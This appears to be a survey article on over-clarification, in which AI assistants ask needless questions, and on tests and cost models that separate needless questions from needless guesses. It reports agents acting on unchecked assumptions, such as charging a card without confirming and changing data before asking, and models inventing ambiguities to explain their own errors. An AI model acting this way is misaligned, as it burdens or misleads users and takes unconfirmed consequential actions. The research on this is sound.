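# Over-clarification: when AI assistants ask unnecessary questions

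## What makes a clarifying question unnecessary?

Over-clarification, or over-asking, is asking questions whose expected benefit is smaller than the inconvenience to the user. Examples include an AI assistant asking for something the user has just said, a fact in a file it could open, or a preference the user does not have. The opposite error is acting on a guess when a short question would have been worth the interruption. In most of the recent tests, assistants ask too few questions by default. Over-asking appears mainly in models instructed or trained to ask.

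Suppose a user uploads a spreadsheet and asks for a bar chart of 2025 sales by region for Monday's slides. The assistant first asks which year the chart should cover, which column holds the regions, whether the user wants one bar for each region, and whether the bars should be blue or green. The request already gives the year, and the assistant can find the region column by opening the spreadsheet. A bar chart by region has one bar for each region, so the user could only answer yes to the third question. The user probably has no preference about the colours on a routine slide, and can change them in seconds. But if the spreadsheet has one column for revenue and another for units sold, "sales" could mean either. The assistant didn't ask which one the user meant, even though the two charts would differ and nothing in the file settles the matter.

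### Terms

A clarifying question is one an assistant asks the user, before or during a task, to learn what the user wants. A request is ambiguous if it has several reasonable readings that lead to different correct results, and clear if it has only one reasonable reading given everything the assistant can see. For example, an otherwise ambiguous request about sales is clear if the spreadsheet has only a revenue column.

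A clarifying question is needless if it is redundant, irrelevant, answerable from context, or about a choice the assistant should make. An assistant makes a needless guess when it acts on an assumption even though asking would have been worth the user's time, for example by plotting revenue for a user who wanted units.

A clarifying question is unnecessary when one reading of a request is much more likely than the rest, even if other readings are possible. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) describes a request as having a set of feasible outputs, one of which the user intends, and a probability distribution over what people mean by it. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, but hardly anyone means that, so the assistant should go ahead without asking. The question of who wins at the end of *Friday Night Lights* is ambiguous, because a book, a film and a television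 series share the title.

In the question-answering data that Zhang and Choi examined by hand, 48% of the ambiguities came from a name or word with more than one referent. Another 44% came from questions with several valid answers. For example, they pair "When did West Germany win the World Cup?" with the clarifying question "Which time?" This clarifying question seems unnecessary, because West Germany won three times and a reply listing all three years is shorter than the exchange.

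Much of the research concerns agents, which are language models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as file search or code execution. In *EA-Bench* (Wan, Xu and Zhao, 2026), for instance, at each step the agent calls a tool, asks the user a question, or submits its work.

A simulated user is a program, usually another language model, that plays the user in tests and training. It has facts the assistant lacks and gives them when asked.

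Training by reward means letting a model attempt tasks many times, scoring each attempt, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Whether the model learns to ask clarifying questions depends on how asking them affects its score.

### Kinds of needless question

Dutta, Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) give the fullest catalogue of these mistakes in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*. They had language models work through ambiguous trivia questions, database queries and chart requests with a simulated user, then looked for recurring errors in the conversations. The models asked almost no needless questions until they were prompted to clarify every ambiguity. The catalogue lists four ways of repeating a question and five ways of asking an irrelevant one. This section groups unnecessary questions differently, by where else the answer could have come from, because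 that is what matters for the user.

A clarifying question is most plainly unnecessary when the user has already answered it. In a run that Wan and colleagues report, a document supplied to the model HY4 included an instruction to send an update notification for each rescheduled meeting, and HY4 asked whether it should send them. Dutta and colleagues found that models questioned entities the user had explicitly named, as if the name were one option among several. They also found that models asked about settled points again in new words, for example asking about the axes of a chart after the user had assigned them. When a request had several open points, the model resolved them one at a time and kept returning to those it had already resolved. *LHAW* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks with missing information, has separate grading flags for repeating a question and for asking about something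 the task prompt states. The distinction is useful because repeated questions call for better tracking of the conversation, while questions the prompt already answers call for closer reading of the request.

Questions that split one point into ever finer ones are harder to classify. Dutta and colleagues describe a user who asks a "why" question and, when the model asks what they mean, says they are asking about capability, not motivation. The model then divides capability into narrower variants and asks about those, and keeps going in a long loop. Each question is technically new, but the user's reply also showed how fine a distinction they cared about. To curb the habit, Dutta and colleagues eventually wrote a prompt that has the model use its own judgment within the category the user has picked.

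Other questions are unnecessary because the assistant could find the answer itself, even though the user never gave it. In an example from Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's model Astra asked whether a credit against a bill had been confirmed and applied or was still pending, although the task file described it as "currently effective". That question might be defensible, since a credit can be effective without having been applied. Kimi K3's request for a delivery address is harder to defend, because the task file listed the address as confirmed. Both tasks succeeded, so the only harm was an avoidable interruption.

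A clarifying question is unnecessary when the context already answers it, and that context includes the wording of the request as well as the files. For example, if a chart request already implies a total, the assistant doesn't need to ask "sum, average, or count?" Dutta and colleagues classify this question as irrelevant rather than as already answered by context.

*Improve plan mode prompt (#9968)*, a revision of the planning instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, separates discoverable facts from preferences and tradeoffs. It instructs the agent to search the code for facts before asking anything, and to ask about preferences and tradeoffs early, with a recommended default that it adopts if no reply comes. A companion revision, *plan prompt (#9975)*, has the heading "Ask a lot, but never ask trivia" and rules out any question that a harmless read-only command could answer.

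A question is irrelevant if no answer to it would change what the assistant should produce. Wan and colleagues test for this by varying the unknown facts across a finite set of possible worlds and checking which variations change the correct output. The size of the smallest set of facts that determines that output is the number of facts an agent needs to request. One answer can also make another question irrelevant. For example, if the customer will collect the parcel, the delivery address no longer matters. The irrelevant questions in the Microsoft catalogue include offers of extra filters nobody mentioned, doubts about whether the chart type the user requested is suitable, and questions about formatting when the uncertainty is about facts.

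An assistant may be right that it lacks information but ask a question that will not get it. *ClarEval* (2026), a test of coding assistants, uses the term "generic querying" for questions such as "Can you provide more details?", which do not specify what is missing. *Asking What Matters* (2026) warns of the reverse problem, a question too technical for the person receiving it, such as one about the internal state of a cache manager.

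Confirmation questions ask the user to approve a reading or step the assistant has already worked out. Dutta and colleagues list them as a form of repetition, in which the model infers the intent correctly but still asks "is this what you mean?" This wastes a turn when the user wants a bar chart, but it may not when the task is a payment. In another of the runs that Wan and colleagues describe, HY4 charged a purchase to the card it assumed the user had designated, without asking, and the order failed the correctness check. The guess was needless, and a confirmation question would have been a minor inconvenience by comparison.

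A question about something the user has already stated can still be necessary if the user asked to confirm it. In *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, operated a web browser for simulated users with different backgrounds. Of the 609 questions the models asked, 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, 23% concerned no requirement at all, and only 24% concerned something the user had left out. Many of the questions were confirmations, and some users had told the agent to let them review before it acted. On tasks that involved an action such as booking or sending, the agents asked a question in 78% of the runs where the user wanted to review first, compared with 16% of those where the user told the agent to act. The share of unnecessary questions must therefore be lower than the 76% in the first two groups,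 though these figures do not show by how much.

The last kind of unnecessary question is about a choice the assistant should make itself, such as the colour of a chart's bars. The answer can't be found in the conversation or anywhere else, and the choice does change the result, but not in a way the user minds. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of how its Claude models should behave, says that requests should be interpreted "neither too literally nor too liberally" and that the assistant should respect standards users would not think to mention, such as staying in the programming language they are already working in. An assistant that asks which language to use has missed that standard. Some open choices are not the assistant's to make, though, and it is hard to tell which ones when the choice has consequences for the user.

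### Why the same question can be needed in one case and needless in another

None of these kinds can be recognised from a question's wording alone. Asking which column of a spreadsheet holds the regions, for example, is necessary only if the assistant can't open the file. Whether a question is necessary also depends on what the assistant remembers. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a household-style case in which a robot asks its user to choose between lookalike objects only after checking its map of the scene and its current camera views. It then stores settled answers as standing preferences, so asking the same question again later would be unnecessary.

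Whether a clarifying question is unnecessary also depends on what the model knows. In *What Is a Clarification?*, Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026) use the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. They call the number of correct answers to a question its world ambiguity, which here is two for every model. Model ambiguity is the number of those answers that a particular model knows and can give. On their account, a model that knows both casts should ask which film the user means, but one that knows only the 2016 cast should answer without asking, because it would say Johansson either way. Their full rule is that a model should abstain if it can give no valid answer, answer if it can give one, and ask if it can give two or more.

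Applying the rule requires knowing which answers a model can reliably give. To estimate this, Tang and colleagues have the model list every plausible answer to the original question. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question to which that answer is the only correct one, then answers the new question several times from scratch. The answer counts if the model gives it consistently. Putting the three-part rule into a prompt brought little consistent improvement over a generic instruction to answer, clarify or abstain. Tang and colleagues also found that larger models can give more of the valid answers to ambiguous trivia questions, although even the strongest fell well short of the full set. A more capable model can therefore have more reason to ask than a weaker one, at least about matters of knowledge.

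The rule has a problem from the user's side. Suppose the user means the 1967 film and the model can give only the 2016 cast. If the model asks which film and the user says 1967, the right response changes from "Scarlett Johansson" to "I don't know", which is better than a confident wrong answer. The question is needless only if the model can't recognise that the older film exists. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out readings a model can recognise but not answer. The model could also avoid the question here by saying which film its answer refers to.

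Finally, whether a question is necessary depends on the user. Dutta and colleagues represent each user by a set of preferences P, the smallest set of specifications that singles out the result this user wants. For example, "seniority" in a request might mean age, rank or joining date, and if the user means rank, P specifies rank. The user does not care about anything outside P, so any reasonable assumption will do there. Their simulated user answers questions about such points with "Please proceed with your best judgment".

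The assistant cannot know P before it asks, so a question can turn out to be unnecessary without having been a mistake. This is why the definition of over-clarification refers to a question's expected benefit rather than to the content of the reply. Dutta and colleagues allow for this by penalising irrelevant questions lightly at the start of a conversation and more heavily once most of the user's preferences are known.

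Asking about something the user has no settled view on can do harm. In one task that Li and colleagues describe, the agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, and all four runs failed. The agent passed the same task when it received the original instruction and asked nothing. Simulated users may be especially prone to this, since 78% of their answers in that test added details absent from the task, and a real customer planning a trip would usually know the year. But the agent could have checked which dates the website offered before asking.

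## When is a question worth its cost?

The definition of over-clarification implies that an assistant should ask a question when the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden on the user. The assistant therefore has to estimate both.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The rule predates language models. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied it to LookOut, a scheduling assistant that Microsoft Research built for Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated from the text how likely the user was to want to make an appointment or see the calendar. It then did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment without asking.

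The system can act, do nothing, or ask, and each option has one value if the user wants the help and another if they don't. The best option is the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its two values weighted by their probabilities. Suppose acting is worth 1 if the user wants an appointment and 0 if they don't, and doing nothing is worth the reverse. Asking is worth 0.8 in both cases because it takes a moment of the user's time. If the user wants the appointment with probability p, the expected utility is p for acting, 1 − p for doing nothing, and 0.8 for asking. The system should therefore do nothing when p is below 20%, act when it is above 80%, and ask in between.

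The more a question bothers the user, the narrower the range of probabilities in which asking is best. If the value of asking is only 0.6, the range shrinks to between 40% and 60%, and below 0.5 it disappears. Horvitz describes how the other values also change with the user's situation. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is focused on something else, so the system should be surer before it acts. A user in a hurry loses more when the system fails to help, so it should act at a lower probability.

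LookOut only had to determine whether the user wanted a service. When a request is ambiguous, the assistant has to determine which of several results the user wants, and *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the calculation for that case. The assistant first works out the expected value of its best action given what it already knows. Then it works out the best action after each reply the user might give, and averages the values of those actions, weighted by how likely each reply is. The question's value of information is the second figure minus the first. The assistant asks the question if that value is larger than the question's cost, and otherwise acts.

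An irrelevant question therefore has no value, even if the reply would tell the assistant a lot about the user. Systems that ask until they are no longer uncertain don't account for this. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compares that approach with REVOIR, a method that asks only when the expected improvement in the answer exceeds the cost of asking. On ambiguous factual questions with GPT-5.4-mini, two methods that aimed to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

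### A price for questions and a price for words

An assistant can also list several answers and let the user pick one. This avoids the exchange but gives the user more to read. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put a price on both. They score a conversation as follows:

reward = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (number of words in the assistant's final answer)

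Accuracy runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. α is the penalty for asking a clarifying question and β is the penalty for each word, both in points of accuracy. Asking is worthwhile when it raises expected accuracy by more than α. Listing several answers is worthwhile when the gain exceeds β times the number of added words. If neither is worthwhile, the assistant should give its best guess. For example, "How many national basketball championships does Louisville have?" could refer to the men's or the women's team. The assistant should ask which team the user means if α is low, give both figures if β is low, and pick one if both penalties are high.

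Berant and colleagues trained a single model, Google's Gemma 2 9B, to adjust to the penalties given in its instructions. They generated many conversations between the model and a simulated user who had one reading of an ambiguous question in mind, with α at 0, 2 or 20 and β at 0.1, 0.7 or 5. For each question and pair of penalties, they found the course of action with the highest average reward across all the readings, then trained the model on the best conversations that followed it. Averaging matters because a lucky guess earns a high reward on one reading even when guessing is a poor choice overall. They repeated the cycle three times.

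The trained model asked less often as the penalty for a question rose. On trivia, it asked in 55% of conversations when there was no penalty, 43% when α was 2, and 18% when α was 20. The same model with only a prompt explaining the penalties asked more often as they rose, as did Gemini 2.5 Flash, which went from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash, a later model, asked less often, going from 34% to 22%.

The table gives Gemma's results on ambiguous questions, averaged over all the prices. The second set of questions was about financial documents that only the assistant could see.

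| Version of Gemma 2 9B | Trivia: reward | Trivia: asked | Finance: reward | Finance: asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | −34.5 | 67% | 11.5 | 18% |
| Prompt with written reasoning | −20.1 | 54% | 33.0 | 16% |
| Always answers directly | 1.3 | 0% | 42.4 | 0% |
| Always asks first | −9.6 | 100% | 45.5 | 100% |
| Trained on prices | 6.6 | 40% | 54.3 | 43% |

On both sets, the prompted model did worse than one that never asked questions. Much of that gap comes from long answers, though. At the highest per-word penalty, a 20-word answer loses 100 points, and the prompted model often listed several answers anyway. Accuracy isolates the benefit better. On ambiguous trivia, the trained model scored 19.9 and the prompted one 16.2.

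The trained model adjusted to the prices better on average than in individual cases. When raising α from 0 to 20 changed the best action for a question, the model made the right change in 45% of the trivia cases and 62% of the financial ones. It also asked for clarification on 26% of the clear trivia questions. Some of these requests did not hurt its score, since asking was free in a third of the price settings, and the best choices in hindsight would still have included asking on 20% of the clear questions.

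### A worked example

Suppose a user asks for a chart of "sales", and there is an 80% chance they mean revenue and a 20% chance they mean units sold. An assistant that plots revenue without asking will be right 80% of the time. If it asks and the user's reply settles the matter, it will always be right. The question therefore adds 20 percentage points of accuracy, and is worth asking if α, the penalty for asking, is below 20. If the probabilities were 95% and 5%, the question would add only 5 points.

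Users also give wrong answers, for instance because they misread the question. If the reply is wrong 15% of the time and the assistant follows it, accuracy after asking is 85%, so the gain in the 80/20 case falls from 20 points to 5. In the 95/5 case, following the reply would lower accuracy from 95% to 85%, so the assistant would do better to ignore it, and asking gains nothing.

| Probabilities of the two readings | User's reply | Accuracy without asking | Accuracy after asking | Gain | If α = 2 | If α = 10 |
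|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80/20 | Always right | 80 | 100 | 20 | Ask | Ask |
| 95/5 | Always right | 95 | 100 | 5 | Ask | Guess |
| 80/20 | Wrong 15% of the time | 80 | 85 | 5 | Ask | Guess |
| 95/5 | Wrong 15% of the time | 95 | 95 (reply ignored) | 0 | Guess | Guess |

When a request has two possible readings, a clarifying question helps only if the user's reply is more likely to be right than the assistant's guess. This assumes the reply is equally likely to be wrong whichever reading the user means.

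Listing both answers can be better still. If the user wants a total instead of a chart, giving both revenue and units might add ten words. At a β of 0.1, those words subtract 1 point, so listing both gives a net gain of 19 points, compared with 18 for asking a question at an α of 2. At a β of 0.7, the words subtract 7 points, and asking is better.

The probabilities are estimates. If the assistant puts revenue at 95% when the true figure is 80%, it will calculate a gain of 5 points from asking instead of 20, and may guess when it should ask. The opposite error leads to needless questions. Dong and colleagues compared the probabilities given by GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with how often the models were right. The probabilities were reasonably accurate in an animal-guessing game but less so in medical diagnosis, where a mistake matters more.

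### Stakes, corrections and delay

Measuring a question's benefit only by the gain in accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. Accounting for the stakes means multiplying that gain by the value of a correct answer. Dong and colleagues gave an agent two guessing tasks, each with a cost of 0.05 per question. Naming the right animal was worth 1, and making the right diagnosis was worth 10. A question that adds 20 percentage points of accuracy is therefore worth 0.2 in the animal game, four times its cost, and 2 in the diagnosis task, forty times its cost. In the example they describe, the agent kept asking about the diagnosis for several rounds after a fixed confidence threshold would have stopped it.

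People also take the stakes into account, though less than this arithmetic suggests. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) had 120 participants rate how likely they would be to ask or act when, for example, a friend wanted a pot from "the cabinet" and the kitchen had one, two or three cabinets. In some scenarios a mistake meant opening the wrong cabinet, and in others it meant breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Having two options instead of one raised the rating for asking by about 20 points out of 100, and a third option added nothing. Higher stakes raised the rating by only an estimated 4.5 points, although the choices were hypothetical.

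Asking first matters less when the user can correct the result. In the 80/20 case, a question takes the user's time on every request, but a correction is needed only one time in five. Guessing is better unless a correction is more than five times as much trouble as answering the question, or more than twenty times in the 95/5 case. Redrawing a chart is unlikely to be that much trouble, but a payment to the wrong person may be impossible to recover. The calculation holds only if the user notices the mistake. A chart labelled only "sales" could mislead someone who wanted units and got revenue.

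Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built corrections into their method, REVOIR, by having the assistant estimate what it would learn from the user's reaction to an answer. They compared conversations that ended with the assistant's answer to ones in which a simulated user could correct it. With the small model Llama-3.1-8B, allowing corrections reduced the total number of questions and corrections for REVOIR but increased it for the other methods.

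Asking selectively also worked better than asking constantly in a test where the user could not correct the result. In simulated cooking tasks, a version of REVOIR with example users in its prompt satisfied 56–59% of the user's unstated preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an agent that always asked. A model fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

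A question can delay the agent as well as interrupt the user, because the user may be away when it arrives. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) weighs delay and interruption separately, along with the user's effort in answering and the agent's own searches for the information. In one of its examples, the interruption, the answer and each period of delay carry a penalty of 1 each, while a search carries a penalty of 0.1. The user is available half the time, and a search has a 50% chance of finding the answer. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, but an agent with other work left on the task should ask at once and keep working while it waits.

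The user then has to answer 75% of the time instead of 50%, but the total cost is slightly lower, at 3.55 units instead of 3.60 for searching first. The number of questions alone is therefore a poor measure of over-asking. When several agents share one user, each question can also delay the others. If two tasks both need an answer and the user is available half the time, the task answered second waits two extra periods on average.

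### Four conditions for a useful question

A question can also fail because the assistant cannot use the reply. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, list four ideal conditions for asking:

1. A direct answer would have been wrong.
2. The question is relevant and the user can answer it.
3. The model could not have given the correct answer without the user's reply, for instance by looking something up.
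4. The model knows enough to answer once the user has replied.

If any of these conditions fails, the user's reply cannot turn a wrong result into a right one. The assistant rarely knows in advance whether its direct answer would be wrong, so it has to use a probability, as in the worked example. The list also doesn't account for the interruption to the user, so a question can meet all four conditions and still not be worth asking.

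Baan and colleagues gave six models 1,832 trivia questions, first as written and then with any ambiguity removed, to measure how much perfect clarification could help. Accuracy rose from 59.1% to 68.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 33.1% to 33.7% for Qwen3-8B. The smaller model often lacked the knowledge to answer even when the question was unambiguous. Across the whole set, perfect clarifying questions would have helped it so little that almost any inconvenience to the user would have outweighed the benefit.

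A method called belief-augmented generation has the model draft ten answers and read them before deciding whether to ask, answer or decline. Asking makes sense if the drafts differ because the question has several readings, but the model should decline if they differ because it is making up facts. The models tested had trouble telling these cases apart, and sometimes invented an ambiguity to explain their own errors. In one kind of case, the drafts named different actors for the same role, and the model asked about film adaptations that do not exist, which the user can't usefully answer. Depending on the model and prompt, 23% to 47% of the trivia questions that the models chose to clarify were not ambiguous.

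### Who sets the cost?

The rule is hard to apply mainly because the assistant doesn't know the true cost of a question. Berant and colleagues supply α and β as inputs and leave inferring them from users' behaviour to future work. Setting the cost too high leads to needless guesses, and setting it too low leads to over-clarification. This also applies in training, where a model that isn't penalized for asking questions has no reason to hold back.

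An assistant that knows the cost of a question can still ask too many if it overestimates the benefit. Dong and colleagues varied the cost per question in their guessing tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash. At costs from 0.01 to 0.05, their method beat the best alternative by 0.34 to 1.36 units of reward. At a cost of 0.20, it scored −0.96, while never asking scored 0. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that assigning the same cost to every question is a simplification.

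*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian et al., 2026) scores questions by how much of the user's attention they take. Each question counts as one unit, plus up to one more if it is hard to read and up to one more if it is not worth asking. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations that contained the same number of questions. Excluding ties, they judged the conversation with the higher total more tiring 75% of the time. Question length predicted their judgments 57% of the time, little better than chance. Needless questions therefore seem to tire people more than useful ones do, although two people's judgments of transcripts are weak evidence of how users feel in their own conversations.

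Users value their attention differently, so Zhang and colleagues report how much a user must value it to prefer one policy for asking questions over another. They tested eight models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-6 Astra, on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Limiting the agents to three questions reduced the attention they required from users by 36% and lowered the task score by 2.8 points out of 100. A user who would give up more than about two points of task score to save one unit of attention is better off with the limit.

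The best limit on questions also depends on how well the model asks them. In the telecom tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 questions on average and gained 31.9 points over not asking, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions and gained 5.5. When Zhang and colleagues valued a unit of attention at three points, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions and the other five with one.

They also tried a cost-benefit check modelled on the one by Dong and colleagues, but it did not reduce the attention cost. This may be because their version weighed the cost of a question against how much the reply would reveal about the user's needs, rather than how much it would improve the result.

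Asking too many questions can make an agent less likely to complete its task. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the success rate of agents on airline and retail tasks rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% with a moderate limit on questions, then levelled off or fell as the limit increased. The extra exchanges clutter the conversation a language model has to work from, whereas an ideal reasoner could ignore an unhelpful reply.

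There is no obvious way to measure every cost on one scale. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that an overlong answer wastes time, while breaking down the wrong door may be irreversible. Asking can also have social consequences, such as appearing incompetent to a superior.

One solution is to let users decide. LookOut let users enter their own values for each outcome or directly set the probabilities at which it would ask and act. REVOIR also accepts penalties set by the user. In its trivia tests, messages carried no penalty up to a set number of words, and the penalty increased beyond that. A probability threshold is probably easier for most users to understand than a penalty in points of accuracy, but the threshold has to change with the stakes.

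## How do tests separate needless questions from needless guesses?

A test that scores only final answers can't detect over-asking. A needless question seldom makes the answer worse, so an assistant that asks about everything will score well unless the test deducts points for questions.

### What happens when questions are free

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, used a GPT-3 model to demonstrate the problem. They made 200 pairs of trivia questions, one clear and one ambiguous in each pair. For example, "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" Their method, CLAM, has the model judge whether a question is ambiguous and ask for clarification only if it is. They compared it with three other versions of the same model: one that answered as usual, one instructed to ask about ambiguous questions, and one that always asked. A second language model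 played the user and could see the clear version of each question.

On accuracy alone, always asking did almost as well as asking selectively. Kuhn and colleagues therefore added an adjusted accuracy, which gives a correct answer only 0.8 of the usual credit if the model asked for clarification of a clear question. The table shows the scores with full credit, 0.8 credit, and a harsher penalty.

| Version of the model | Full credit | 0.8 credit after a needless question | 0.5 credit after a needless question |
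|---|---|---|---|
| Answers as usual | 34.25 | 34.25 | 34.25 |
| Instructed to ask if ambiguous | 37.50 | 37.50 | 37.50 |
| Always asks | 53.50 | 48.25 | 40.37 |
| CLAM | 54.75 | 54.40 | 53.88 |

Each drop in score measures how often a needless question came before a correct answer. With half credit for those answers, always asking lost 13.1 points, which corresponds to 105 of the 400 questions. CLAM lost 0.9 points, which corresponds to 7.

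Kuhn and colleagues call the value of 0.8 arbitrary, though CLAM ranked first at every value they tried. The penalty also misses some needless questions, because it applies only to correct answers. A model that asks a needless question and then answers wrong scores zero, the same as if it had answered wrong without asking.

### Two rates instead of one score

Measuring needless questions and needless guesses separately avoids having to choose a penalty. Recall is the share of ambiguous requests on which the assistant asks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clear requests on which it asks. An assistant that always asks scores 100% on both, and one that never asks scores 0%. A good asking policy has high recall and a low false-alarm rate.

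A test needs both ambiguous and clear requests to measure both rates, and the proportions matter. Suppose an assistant asks on 80% of ambiguous requests and 10% of clear ones. The table shows the results for 100 requests, assuming it asks one question each time and that its questions about ambiguous requests are useful.

| Ambiguous requests | Clear requests | Useful questions | Needless questions | Needless share of all questions |
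|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 90 | 8 | 9 | 53% |

If every request in a test is ambiguous, the assistant can't raise a false alarm, so even one that always asks would look perfect. If nine requests in ten are clear, more than half of the assistant's questions are needless, even though it asks about clear and ambiguous requests at the same rates as before. People who mostly make clear requests would find it far more annoying than a half-and-half test suggests. Scores that include question precision, such as the Ask-F1 of some agent tests, can also shift with the mix of clear and ambiguous requests.

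The two rates also help to distinguish an assistant that can't recognise ambiguity from one that recognises it but is too reluctant or too ready to ask. Signal-detection theory, which studies how observers tell signals from noise, calls the ability to tell the cases apart sensitivity and the readiness to respond the criterion. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to decisions about when a language model should act. With recall as the hit rate, the standard formulas are:

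sensitivity d′ = z(recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ × [z(recall) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a normal distribution. It is 0 at 50%, positive above that and negative below. An assistant with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has a d′ of 2.12 and a c of +0.22. Another with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 20% has the same d′ but a c of −0.22. Both make the right decision 85% of the time on a test in which half the requests are ambiguous. They are equally good at recognising ambiguity, but the second asks more readily.

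*Sensitivity or Criterion?* tests when models use tools, rather than when they ask questions. On one existing test, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on the two kinds of case), at 0.65 and 0.64. Gemma rarely called a tool even when it should have, while Phi called one in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. Adjusting a model's internal activity shifted its criterion without significantly changing its sensitivity. Accuracy then rose in models that had been too reluctant to act and fell in those that had been too ready to. If asking works the same way, telling an assistant to ask more should help one that guesses too much and harm one that already asks too often, without making either better at recognising ambiguity.

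Both rates depend on how difficult the examples are. A test full of obviously clear requests produces fewer false alarms than one with many borderline cases, such as the Boston example, so a false-alarm rate of 10% on one test is not necessarily better than 20% on another.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests tool-using agents for the two errors on separate sets of tasks. The agents changed data before asking anything in 38.8% of 495 runs on ambiguous tasks. On clear tasks, the rate of needless clarification ranged from 2.6% of runs for Gemini 3 Flash to 17.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A run counts as needless clarification only if it ended in a question, with no data changed and the goal unmet, so the rate excludes needless questions that agents asked before finishing a task. Gemini 3.1 Pro also completed the fewest clear tasks, partly because every run counted as needless clarification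 is by definition a failure.

### Counting mistakes within a conversation

Recall and the false-alarm rate treat each request as a single decision. But an assistant may ask one useful question about an ambiguous request and then four needless ones. A test has to score the whole conversation to catch this.

*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a single score to separate needless questions from needless guesses. A model earns 1 point for identifying what the simulated user meant, and loses points for the length of its messages and for questions that are redundant or miss the point. On ambiguous factual questions, Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both identified the right meaning about 79% of the time, but Scout averaged 2.1 turns and scored 0.44, while GPT-4.1 averaged 1.2 turns and scored 0.66.

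A single score may not show why a model did badly, though. K2-Think V2 identified the right meaning 74% of the time, but its reward was −4.24. Most of the loss came from how much the model wrote, even though its average of 4.1 turns suggests over-asking. The deduction for length was 4.58 points, while the penalties took off only 0.48.

Dutta and colleagues keep the kinds of mistake separate. Their simulated user has a set of preferences that the request left open. At each turn, the model either proposes an answer or asks a question. The simulated user responds to an answer by stating any preferences it violates, and to a question by revealing any of the open preferences it concerns. The conversation ends when an answer satisfies all the open preferences, or after ten turns.

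A(t, p) is 1 if the user reveals preference p at turn t, and 0 otherwise. Q(t, p) is 1 if the model asks about point p at turn t, and 0 otherwise. A condition in square brackets equals 1 if true and 0 if false.

An incorrect assumption is a preference that the user has to state as a correction because the model didn't ask about it:

incorrect assumptions = Σ A(t, p) × [Q(t, p) = 0], summed over all turns t and all p in P

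A repeated question concerns a point that the model has already asked about or the user has already settled:

repeated questions = Σ Q(t, p) × [Q(s, p) = 1 or A(s, p) = 1 at some earlier turn s], summed over all turns t and all points p, whether in P or not

An irrelevant question concerns a point outside P, and it counts for more as the conversation goes on:

irrelevant questions = Σ Q(t, p) ÷ I^(1 − r(t)/|P|), summed over all turns t and all p outside P

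Here, I is the number of sensible interpretations of the request, |P| is the number of preferences in P, and r(t) is how many of those preferences the user has revealed or the model has guessed correctly by turn t. For example, "How many goals did Ronaldo score?" could refer to Cristiano Ronaldo or the Brazilian Ronaldo, so I is 2 and |P| is 1. An irrelevant question counts as ½ before the choice of player is settled and as 1 afterwards. If a request has two ambiguous points with two interpretations each, I is 4. An irrelevant question then counts as ¼ at the start, ½ once one point is settled, and 1 once both are.

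Dutta and colleagues added the discount partly because full penalties would push models towards guessing. But the discount can be very large. If there are three open points, each with two possible readings, a model could begin with eight irrelevant questions and get the same penalty as for asking one at the end. Many users would probably find the eight questions worse. The formulas also count an irrelevant question twice if the model repeats it, once as irrelevant and once as repeated.

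### GPT-5.4 with and without an instruction to ask

Dutta and colleagues applied these counts to GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from early 2026. They used trivia questions from AmbigQA, database queries from Ambrosia and chart requests from nvBench 2.0. They ran each request once for every interpretation, with a simulated user who had that interpretation in mind, so the 1,142 trivia questions produced 3,649 conversations.

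In one condition, the model received no guidance about ambiguity. In another, the prompt said the queries would be ambiguous and told the model to clarify every ambiguity and make no assumptions. A third condition used a prompt that Dutta and colleagues had optimised to reduce all three kinds of mistake. The table gives the average number of turns and mistakes per conversation. The clean share is the percentage of conversations with no mistakes.

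| Test and instruction | Accuracy | Turns | Incorrect assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Clean share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia: none | 63.5% | 1.90 | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
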